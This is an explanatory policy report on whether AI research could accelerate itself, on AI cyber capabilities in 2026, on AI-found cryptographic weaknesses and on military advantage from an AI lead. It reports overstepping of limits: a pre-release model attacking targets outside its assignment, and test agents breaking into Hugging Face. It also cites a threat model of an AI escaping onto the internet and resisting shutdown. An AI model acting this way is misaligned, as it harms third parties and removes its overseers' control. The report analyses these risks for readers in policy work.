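The trend in the first column cannot continue for ever. Each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 19 months, making software quality infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

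The table also leaves out any immediate speedup from full automation, which could matter more to a government than the exact value of r. All three cases start at today's pace, but replacing thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would presumably raise that pace straight away, unless something else were in short supply. Full automation could therefore produce a capability jump even if r were below 1 and the acceleration soon faded.

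### How uncertain the estimates are

Chan and colleagues took λ and β from an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, averaging their results for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r in that analysis range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent credible intervals, which have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if the analysis is sound, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for two of the three subfields are compatible with progress that slows down after full automation.

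The estimates may also be too high, because companies were rapidly increasing their computing power in the same years. Some ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little. Part of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing while AI systems took over the research, r would be lower than the historical estimates.

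Other errors run in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use software tools. One brilliant researcher may also achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case more capable systems would add more to the workforce than the equation allows. The measure of labour is rough too, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. Such rough estimates make an explosion plausible but give only weak support for calling it likely.

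### What could slow the loop down

The equation has only one ingredient, labour. Real research also takes computing power, data and time.

**Computing power for experiments.** AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips, and a company cannot copy chips as it copies software. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a large workforce can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the number of chips limits research output, however many researchers are added.

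Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two must be easy to substitute for each other, which means σ is high. This method gave an estimate of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as a company's biggest training runs, so that each experiment becomes more expensive as those runs grow. Under that assumption, σ was about zero, which would make a software-only explosion implausible.

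The data cannot show which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and the figures for research computing are mostly guesses. Whitfill and Wu set research computing at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier-sized experiments, which is the quantity they need to measure for their second version. The ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

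Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already use very small models to make some predictions about what will work in large ones. An AI workforce might get better at this, which would ease the shortage of chips.

Chan and colleagues cite projections that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. This method suits AI research because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It suits biology much less because laboratory experiments are slow and expensive. A sudden acceleration in AI progress might therefore leave some fields well behind others.

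If AI systems can do most but not all research tasks, people have to do the rest, and their speed may limit the whole project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Under this estimate, unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks would raise research output only about sixfold, while the same labour on 90 percent of tasks would raise it about 370-fold.

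An explosion is still possible without full automation, but only if AI systems keep taking over more tasks while also needing less computing power for the tasks they already do. If they only take over more tasks, a company has to spread the same chips across more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. The return on taking over tasks, which Tadepalli derives partly from METR's time horizons, is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

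An explosion occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so 49 percent is probably too high if those shortages are serious.

Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) also found that an explosion could happen even if some tasks still require humans. Chan and colleagues report that this result covers software and hardware research together and holds only if automation advances quickly enough in both. The result shows only what is possible in principle, because nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

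Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two costs, only one of which AI systems can reduce. Suppose each cost is $50 million. If AI systems cut the one they can reduce to a tenth, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Eliminating that cost entirely would save only another $5 million. To outside observers, the first improvement would look like the start of an explosion, although almost no further gains were available.

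**Long training runs.** A frontier training run can take three months or more, and faster thinking does not shorten it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that runaway growth of the kind in the table's first column is impossible unless the generation time, meaning the time for one trip around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero.

He illustrates the point with a thought experiment from the 1980s by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computers double in speed every two years, and then AI systems running on them take over designing them. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the pace settles at four doublings a year. Speed then grows 16-fold every year, which is very fast but is still steady exponential growth rather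 than an explosion towards infinity.

A similar minimum would slow progress early in Chan and colleagues' example, where the third doubling already takes less than three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, progress would level off at one and a half times today's pace. But a single run can include several doublings' worth of discoveries, and companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it. It is unclear how much either would raise that limit.

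Ord thinks a minimum generation time probably exists, but he does not find this reassuring. If AI systems made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, each year would still bring a decade's worth of AI progress. That would satisfy the first premise of the argument for preparing, even though an economist might not call it an explosion.

**Limits on parallel work.** A million researchers cannot finish in a day what one researcher does in a million days, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Chan and colleagues, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell, warn that the equation may fail for extremely large workforces. Economists have tested equations like it on technologies that grew by a few percent a year.

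This problem is more serious because λ is 1.40 in their central example. At that value, doubling the workforce increases the speed of progress by a factor of about 2.6, as if extra researchers made one another more productive. Ord, Tadepalli, and Whitfill and Wu all assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers in a crowded field duplicate work. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on r, but how quickly its pace changes depends on the gap between λ and β, which is smaller when both numbers are smaller and r is the same.

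### How much AI research AI systems already do

All these calculations concern research that AI systems do largely or entirely by themselves. Judging by their own figures, Anthropic and OpenAI are still some way from this, although they have moved towards it quickly.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code at Anthropic written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic has also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing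 used to run AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not publish the share itself, which may have been very small at the start.

Each company produced these figures about itself, and both have commercial reasons to look advanced. The figures are also easy to misread, because code is only one part of research and AI systems tend to take over the easier parts first. Even if 26 percent of Anthropic's research work now took no time, a project whose steps had to be done in order would still take 74 percent as long as before, so it would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

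Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. People may misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 study by METR, AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

Existing benchmarks mostly test programming and provide little evidence about whether AI systems can choose which ideas to pursue. They also don't measure how many AI mistakes human reviewers miss, which could cancel out some of the time saved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research budget goes on computing power instead of staff. It also suggests controlled trials that compare people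 working with and without AI.

### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to test whether the loop could already keep accelerating without more human staff or computing power. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, meaning that a model of a given quality takes half the computing power to train. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, so they calculate that each point must make research about 15 percent more productive.

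The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is accurate, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9 percent. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 48 percent, and the effect would shrink with each cycle. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that it measures help with engineering work, which is only part of research.

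A loop below the threshold could still more than double the pace of progress, though that progress would not be self-sustaining. In the same equations, a 1 percent increase in research effort from outside, such as new staff, would eventually improve efficiency by about 2.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and the more recent points probably added more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last ten points, each would have added about 15 percent, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

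Their threshold is uncertain. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year that covers the whole development process. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort has probably grown faster than they assume, now that AI systems do so much of the coding, and this would raise the threshold again. The rate of efficiency progress is also the main unknown in Tadepalli's simulations, where it accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

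METR later found that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, which is consistent with a loop that is strong but not yet self-sustaining. This does not prove that the loop caused the change. Staff numbers at frontier companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold, which could explain some of the speed-up.

Naam's objection that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals also applies here, because the frontier as a whole has kept advancing at roughly its old pace. This steady pace is good evidence that an intelligence explosion has not begun, but weaker evidence that AI labour adds little. If research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency growing steadily, AI systems could be doing much useful work without visibly speeding up progress.

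More data would help but may not settle the question in advance. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what companies spend on running AI systems for research, which their calculation needs. Ord adds that a few months of faster or slower growth can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on whether the growth continues at capability levels nobody has yet observed. He suggests that governments could require companies to report how long their training runs and other development cycles take, since a fall in these times would be a useful sign.

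An acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up first on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than on everything the economy needs. Growth in the wider economy might then hardly change. This is less reassuring for national security, because a computer can also check whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked.

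## What did AI change in cyber security and cryptography in 2026?

If AI progresses fastest on tasks that a computer can check, rapid progress should appear early in cyber security, which makes 2026 the first real test of the argument for preparing. That year, an AI model completed a long simulated network attack for the first time, and OpenAI placed a model in its highest category of cyber risk. In December, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. How each event affects the argument depends on how far people had foreseen it, how much warning there was and what harm followed.

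### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are computer networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company's internal network. To take it over, an attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

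In AISI's test, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of the attack. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent.

Before Mythos Preview, a count of completed attacks would have shown only failures. The step counts gave earlier warning, much as one would expect from Schaeffer and colleagues' work on partial credit.

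AISI also estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It first estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, and early in 2026 it shortened the estimate to less than five. Task length would grow less than threefold a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models had exceeded both trends. Continued progress was therefore predictable, but a government that had planned around the first estimate would have been too slow within months.

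The range lacks one important difficulty of a real attack, which is active defenders. In a real company, security staff may notice strange behaviour and disconnect a machine or change the passwords during the attack. On the range, a model faces no consequences for behaviour that would be easy to detect. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended network. They are better evidence about small organisations, many of which have nobody watching their systems at night.

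In a later test, published in September, AISI examined attacks that nobody had requested. In a full simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, through their software suppliers, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber requests, so the figure does not describe the public product. The increase also combines changes in what the model can do and in what it tends to do without instructions, and the two are hard to separate.

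In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until about a week after the attack ended, so a government is unlikely to have found out sooner. The attack did not cause the large-scale damage that premise 5 describes, but it showed that AI agents could break into a working company's systems, not just practice networks.

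### OpenAI's move from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts the company's models by risk. In the 2025 version, a model counts as "High" risk for cyber security if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

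GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security, which it did as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and paused any of its internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, almost seven months after the first High model.

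OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak.

The levels gave some useful warning. OpenAI had defined Critical before any model reached it, and after the High classification in February, governments could tell which level came next. But the specific public warning about Astra came only 25 days before its classification and 27 days before its release, slightly less than the 30 days of early access that the June executive order encourages. OpenAI may have told officials more in private.

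The classification is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product. A company has a reason to understate a risk that would delay a release, and sometimes a reason to advertise how powerful its model is. AISI's simulation supports the view that Astra is much more capable than its predecessor, but it does not directly test whether Astra meets the definition of Critical. The restrictions also don't protect anyone from a similar model that another developer releases without them.

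### Preparing for quantum computers

The cryptography case began with quantum computers, which use the laws of quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. Most secure communication on the internet depends on public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and a related key stays secret. The method is safe as long as nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. In RSA, one of the oldest such methods, this would require splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and achieves similar security with much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems.

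No quantum computer able to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography is known to exist. Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that progress may produce one in the coming decade. Post-quantum cryptography, a family of encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, is meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves before then. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent ten years choosing and testing the new methods.

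On June 22, 2026, President Trump set deadlines for the most important federal systems in Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. The order has separate deadlines for key establishment, which is how two computers agree on a secret key for a conversation, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Two days later, Vought, who directs the White House budget office, added a deadline for all remaining systems.

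| Deadline | Who has to change | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2030 | Federal systems of high value or high impact | Key establishment |
| December 31, 2030 | Covered federal contractors, under a rule still to be made | Compliance with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones |
| December 31, 2031 | Federal systems of high value or high impact | Digital signatures |
| 2035 | Remaining federal systems | Full migration, depending on risk and available products |

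The table leaves out national security systems, such as classified and military networks, which follow separate rules. The order's 2030 date covers only the systems listed in the table, although some news reports said the order had moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

Key establishment comes first because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and read it once someone breaks the method that protected the key. Forged signatures are dangerous too, but a forger can start only after the break. A migration deadline is not enough by itself to protect secrets, because a message sent with the old methods in 2029 that has to stay secret until 2039 is at risk if anyone breaks those methods before then.

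The order shows that preparation can take many years even when a government accepts the danger and knows the remedy. NIST worked for ten years first, and agencies then received another four and a half years for their most important systems and about nine for the rest. They have to find every place where they use the old methods, often in old equipment or outside suppliers' software. Vought's memo gives them until 2027 for planning and inventories alone.

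None of this preparation was for AI. The order's stated reason is the threat from large-scale quantum computers.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common way to encrypt data once two computers share a key. Neither result affected systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Still, they were an early public sign that AI models could contribute to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes.

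A more surprising result followed on November 30, when Anthropic published four papers based on the work of unreleased Claude models. The papers deal with lattices, regular grids of points that can extend through hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids are very hard, such as finding two unusually close points from an awkward description of the grid. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of such problems. Both use structured lattices, whose regular patterns keep the keys short. Methods based on unstructured lattices, which lack those patterns, are slower.

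The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. That means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Such an algorithm eventually outperforms an exponential one as the problem grows, but it may perform far worse at ordinary sizes.

Suppose, for example, that an old method needs 2^n steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 2 to the power of 20(log₂ n)². At n = 256, the old method takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1280, so the new method is far slower. At n = 4,096, the old method takes 2^4096 steps and the new one takes 2^2880, so the new method is far faster, although both are far too slow to use. Anthropic's algorithm likewise has an advantage only for keys much longer than anyone uses, and at real key sizes it is far slower than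 existing attacks.

NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports, from three independent researchers, that the attack at real sizes would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine. The observable universe does not contain enough atoms to build it. The Tech Portal instead gives a 302-digit number of quantum operations. Since 2^1000 has 302 digits, both reports probably use the same estimate but differ on whether it counts qubits or operations.

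The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, assessed the results. It agreed that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks on the NIST standards. But according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group expects improvements soon and considers it an open question whether they could ever make an attack on the actual standards practical. The group also concluded that making keys longer, the usual response to a better attack, would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

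The panel's judgement carries weight because its members are specialists and Anthropic published the papers and proofs for others to check. The panel is not fully independent of Anthropic, which had shared drafts with several members beforehand. But its findings were not all reassuring, and outside researchers reached similar conclusions.

Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on mainstream unstructured lattices, and none that would run on an ordinary computer against either type of lattice. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Christopher Peikert, a University of Michigan cryptographer and member of the review group, said that those designs looked more secure as a result, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

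Nothing suggests that the lattice result harmed anyone's security, but it led to a week of rumours, which Anthropic accidentally made worse. On November 29, one of its security engineers posted a link to the review group's website without explanation, and speculation spread that AI had broken the encryption behind banks and messaging apps. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes a mathematician who blamed the weeks of secrecy, since the finding was harmless in the short term.

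The result matters to governments mainly because it weakens confidence in the replacement for today's encryption before most organisations have installed it. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest methods available.

The usual advice in this situation is cryptographic agility, which means building systems whose owners can quickly replace one cryptographic method with another. The review group also recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. Vought's memo describes hybrids as an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap, but it tells agencies to make their priority systems agile.

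### The warning of December 2

Two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies published a joint statement about AI and cryptography. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks. They wrote that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use".

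The statement did not name the affected methods. According to The Paypers, a payments industry news site, it said the agencies had examined the matter with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies still wanted government and industry to upgrade their systems faster, because they expected criminals and hostile states to gain similar AI capabilities. They gave no new deadline or technical requirement.

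The discoveries could still endanger a few valuable targets soon, or many targets later, without posing an "immediate and widespread" danger. In a separate release quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing together a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. The two descriptions are compatible, but they give very different impressions when read alone.

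The NSA also told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list every use of public-key methods, plan to replace equipment that cannot be upgraded, and isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that firmware signatures are a priority. A device uses these signatures to check that updates to its firmware, the basic software built into it, are genuine. If the checking method is fixed in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the whole device. Purchases for national security systems had to meet the new standards from January 1, 2027, which left little time.

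The advice contained a few clues about the discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods not approved for government use, including some that protect websites and sign software. For systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods, the NSA accepted larger versions of established ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. In the guidance, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the methods it wanted removed.

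The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read this as a possible reason to abandon some 256-bit elliptic curves more quickly, especially P-256 and Curve25519. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that this is an inference from indirect wording, which the NSA has not confirmed. Google and Mozilla nevertheless announced the next day that they would move away from P-256.

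Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, went further, saying that he had been briefed and that people should treat everything based on RSA or elliptic curves as affected, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. This is hard to reconcile with the NSA's acceptance of larger RSA keys, unless the NSA considers them safe for short-term use as a stopgap. Prince may also have been simplifying his advice for a broad audience. Outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is right without the details.

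### What the AI companies had found

The government's warning was probably not about the lattice papers, though the suspicion was reasonable at first because Anthropic had published them only two days before and several news reports presented the two events together. The agencies referred to companies in the plural, and the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards in place. Telling everyone to adopt lattice-based methods faster would have been a strange response to a warning about lattices.

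On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government's announcement had referred to these findings, which are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a software update can fix them only by changing the method. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

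Neither company has published its methods or the exact dates of its discoveries, and nobody outside a small circle knows how much the new attacks cost. In a second-hand account, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) writes that nobody had broken RSA-2048, the common version with 2,048-bit keys. He also relays a December 3 New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier, before the rumours began, to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. At the time, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed this.

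If the report is accurate, the government had weeks of private warning before it told the public. A pause would delay new attacks only if no one else could find them. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies had just found weaknesses independently, which supports her point. But both used unreleased models that few developers could match, so a short pause might still have gained some time.

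The discoveries are also worth stealing. Philip Reiner, head of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies need to protect their models like the national security assets they have become. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption.

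### Why experts urged calm

Much of the advice in the first days of December was to speed up migration without panicking. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also called for organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to migrate faster, but in a measured way. Under the centre's existing timeline, large organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

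One reason to stay calm was that panic could have led to mistakes. A company that heard AI had attacked post-quantum encryption might have stopped switching to it. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that this would leave the company with older methods such as RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Hurried changes to encryption can also lock people out of their own systems or introduce new flaws.

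There is better reason for calm about the lattice papers than about the private discoveries, because any cryptographer can read the papers and calculate how much computation the attack needs. For the private discoveries, the public has to rely on the agencies and companies, which know the details but also have reasons to avoid a panic. Some early reassurance was a guess. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought a rumour about RSA had prompted the NSA's advice. Two days after the magazine published his comment, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that real findings were behind the advice.

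The actions of companies that have seen the evidence are informative, though not conclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Changes like these are expensive, so the companies probably didn't make them only for show. But a company that mostly runs its own modern software can move much faster than a government with decades of old equipment, so these dates are a poor guide to how quickly an agency could migrate.

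Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the new weaknesses, and it is too early to know whether there will be one. If a practical attack on the old methods appeared at the end of 2027, it would come three years before the federal deadline for key establishment and four years before the one for signatures. This is the gap that premise 4 predicts. The gap would be much larger if the government had waited for an AI company to find a weakness before developing and testing replacements.

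People preparing for today's encryption to fail mostly expected a quantum computer to be the cause. Their preparations happened to suit the new danger too, because the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics from the methods in which AI models found weaknesses. This favours measures that protect against several possible causes of the same failure. But a faster migration to the new standards cannot protect encrypted data that other states have already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting such data now, and it will stay secret only as long as the old methods last.

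## How could a lead in AI become a strategic advantage over other states?

The AI companies that found weaknesses in encryption in 2026 shared them with the US government. A state that found the same weaknesses in secret might have read its rivals' messages until they changed their encryption. Code-breaking can be very valuable, but it doesn't by itself let one country dictate terms to another. Some supporters of early preparation fear that a lead in AI could do so by giving one state a decisive advantage, meaning a military position so strong that no rival could resist it.

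### Five security problems

A decisive advantage is one of five security problems in Mitre's testimony, which drew on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. He called the source of such an advantage a "wonder weapon", a capability that emerges suddenly and strongly favours whoever has it first. His example was a cyber attack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return. Mitre did not claim that anyone had found a technical path to such a weapon, but in the recorded version of his testimony he asked officials to look for one.

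Generous, Cook and Pruet work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), they likewise knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, but this did not reassure them, because a country that made one would try to keep it secret. The search for one has also become much cheaper. They estimate that a team of six mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Most would be worthless, but a computer can check them quickly, and an attacker needs only one that works.

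AI could also shift the balance of power gradually, without any single weapon. Mitre expected it to affect several long-standing military contests, such as that between hiders and finders. Countries that rely on hiding submarines or mobile missile launchers would lose some protection if AI made them easier to pick out in sensor data, but would gain if it produced better decoys. In a paper on international security, OpenAI stressed more general abilities, including faster scientific discovery, better planning and a better understanding of events. It is not obvious which country would benefit most. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how either the United States or China might gain or lose power.

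Mitre's third problem is a "malicious mentor", an AI system that explains to non-experts how to make dangerous weapons. Instructions alone don't produce a weapon, but AI agents could also do some of the work. A country's lead in AI offers little protection against this, because the danger grows as capable models spread.

The fourth problem is an AI system that acts independently, for example by escaping onto the internet and resisting attempts to turn it off. The country with the most advanced AI might be the first to face this, and could lose control of its system despite its lead. The last problem is instability, including the danger of pre-emptive attacks based on a mistaken belief.

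### What a disabling cyber attack would need

Suppose country A leads in AI and wants to disable country B's command systems, the networks B's leaders use to learn of an attack and give orders to their forces. Even excellent software would not be enough to disable them.

To gain a strategic advantage over state B, state A must first have a capability that B lacks. If B's own AI systems can find the flaws that A has found, B can repair them before A uses them. A's advantage therefore depends on the difference between its skill at attacking and B's skill at defending, which a general benchmark score does not measure. Others may also find the flaws, as happened with weaknesses in encryption.

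A also needs access to the systems it wants to attack. Many critical systems are air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the outside world. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. An attacker can sometimes get software across on a memory stick or through a supplier, but that depends on what people inside the system do, so A cannot time it for the start of a war.

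The attack must then work almost everywhere at once. If B has 50 independent channels for ordering a response and A has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one, A has only about an 8 percent chance of disabling them all. With a 99 percent chance per channel, the overall chance rises to 60 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of disabling all 50, A needs a 99.9 percent chance on each. A flaw shared by all the channels would make the task much easier, so B has good reason to use different software in different systems. A also cannot rehearse on B's real network without revealing the plan.

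The flaw and the plan must both stay secret until the attack. If B learns of the flaw, B can fix it. If B learns of the plan but cannot find the flaw, B may attack first.

Finally, B must be unable to retaliate by other means. Mitre's hypothetical strike disables only the victim's cyber forces, so B would still have its aircraft, missiles and submarines. Some of their commanders might have orders for what to do if they lose contact with the capital.

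These conditions help explain why cyber weapons have rarely achieved as much as people expected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, RAND, 2026) describes three obstacles that have mostly confined them to tactical uses. Attackers struggle to predict the effects of an operation, secrecy rules hinder planning, and there are too few experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Of the three, Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts most, and therefore to significantly increase the strategic potential of cyber attacks.

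More experts would help A attack many targets at once, and some of them could build better models of B's network. But A's leaders still wouldn't have a copy of the real network to test attacks on, so they would be unsure what a strike would do. A disarming strike depends heavily on predicting its effects, and AI seems likely to help less with prediction than with the supply of experts. Weisiger adds that Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society, despite having every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine.

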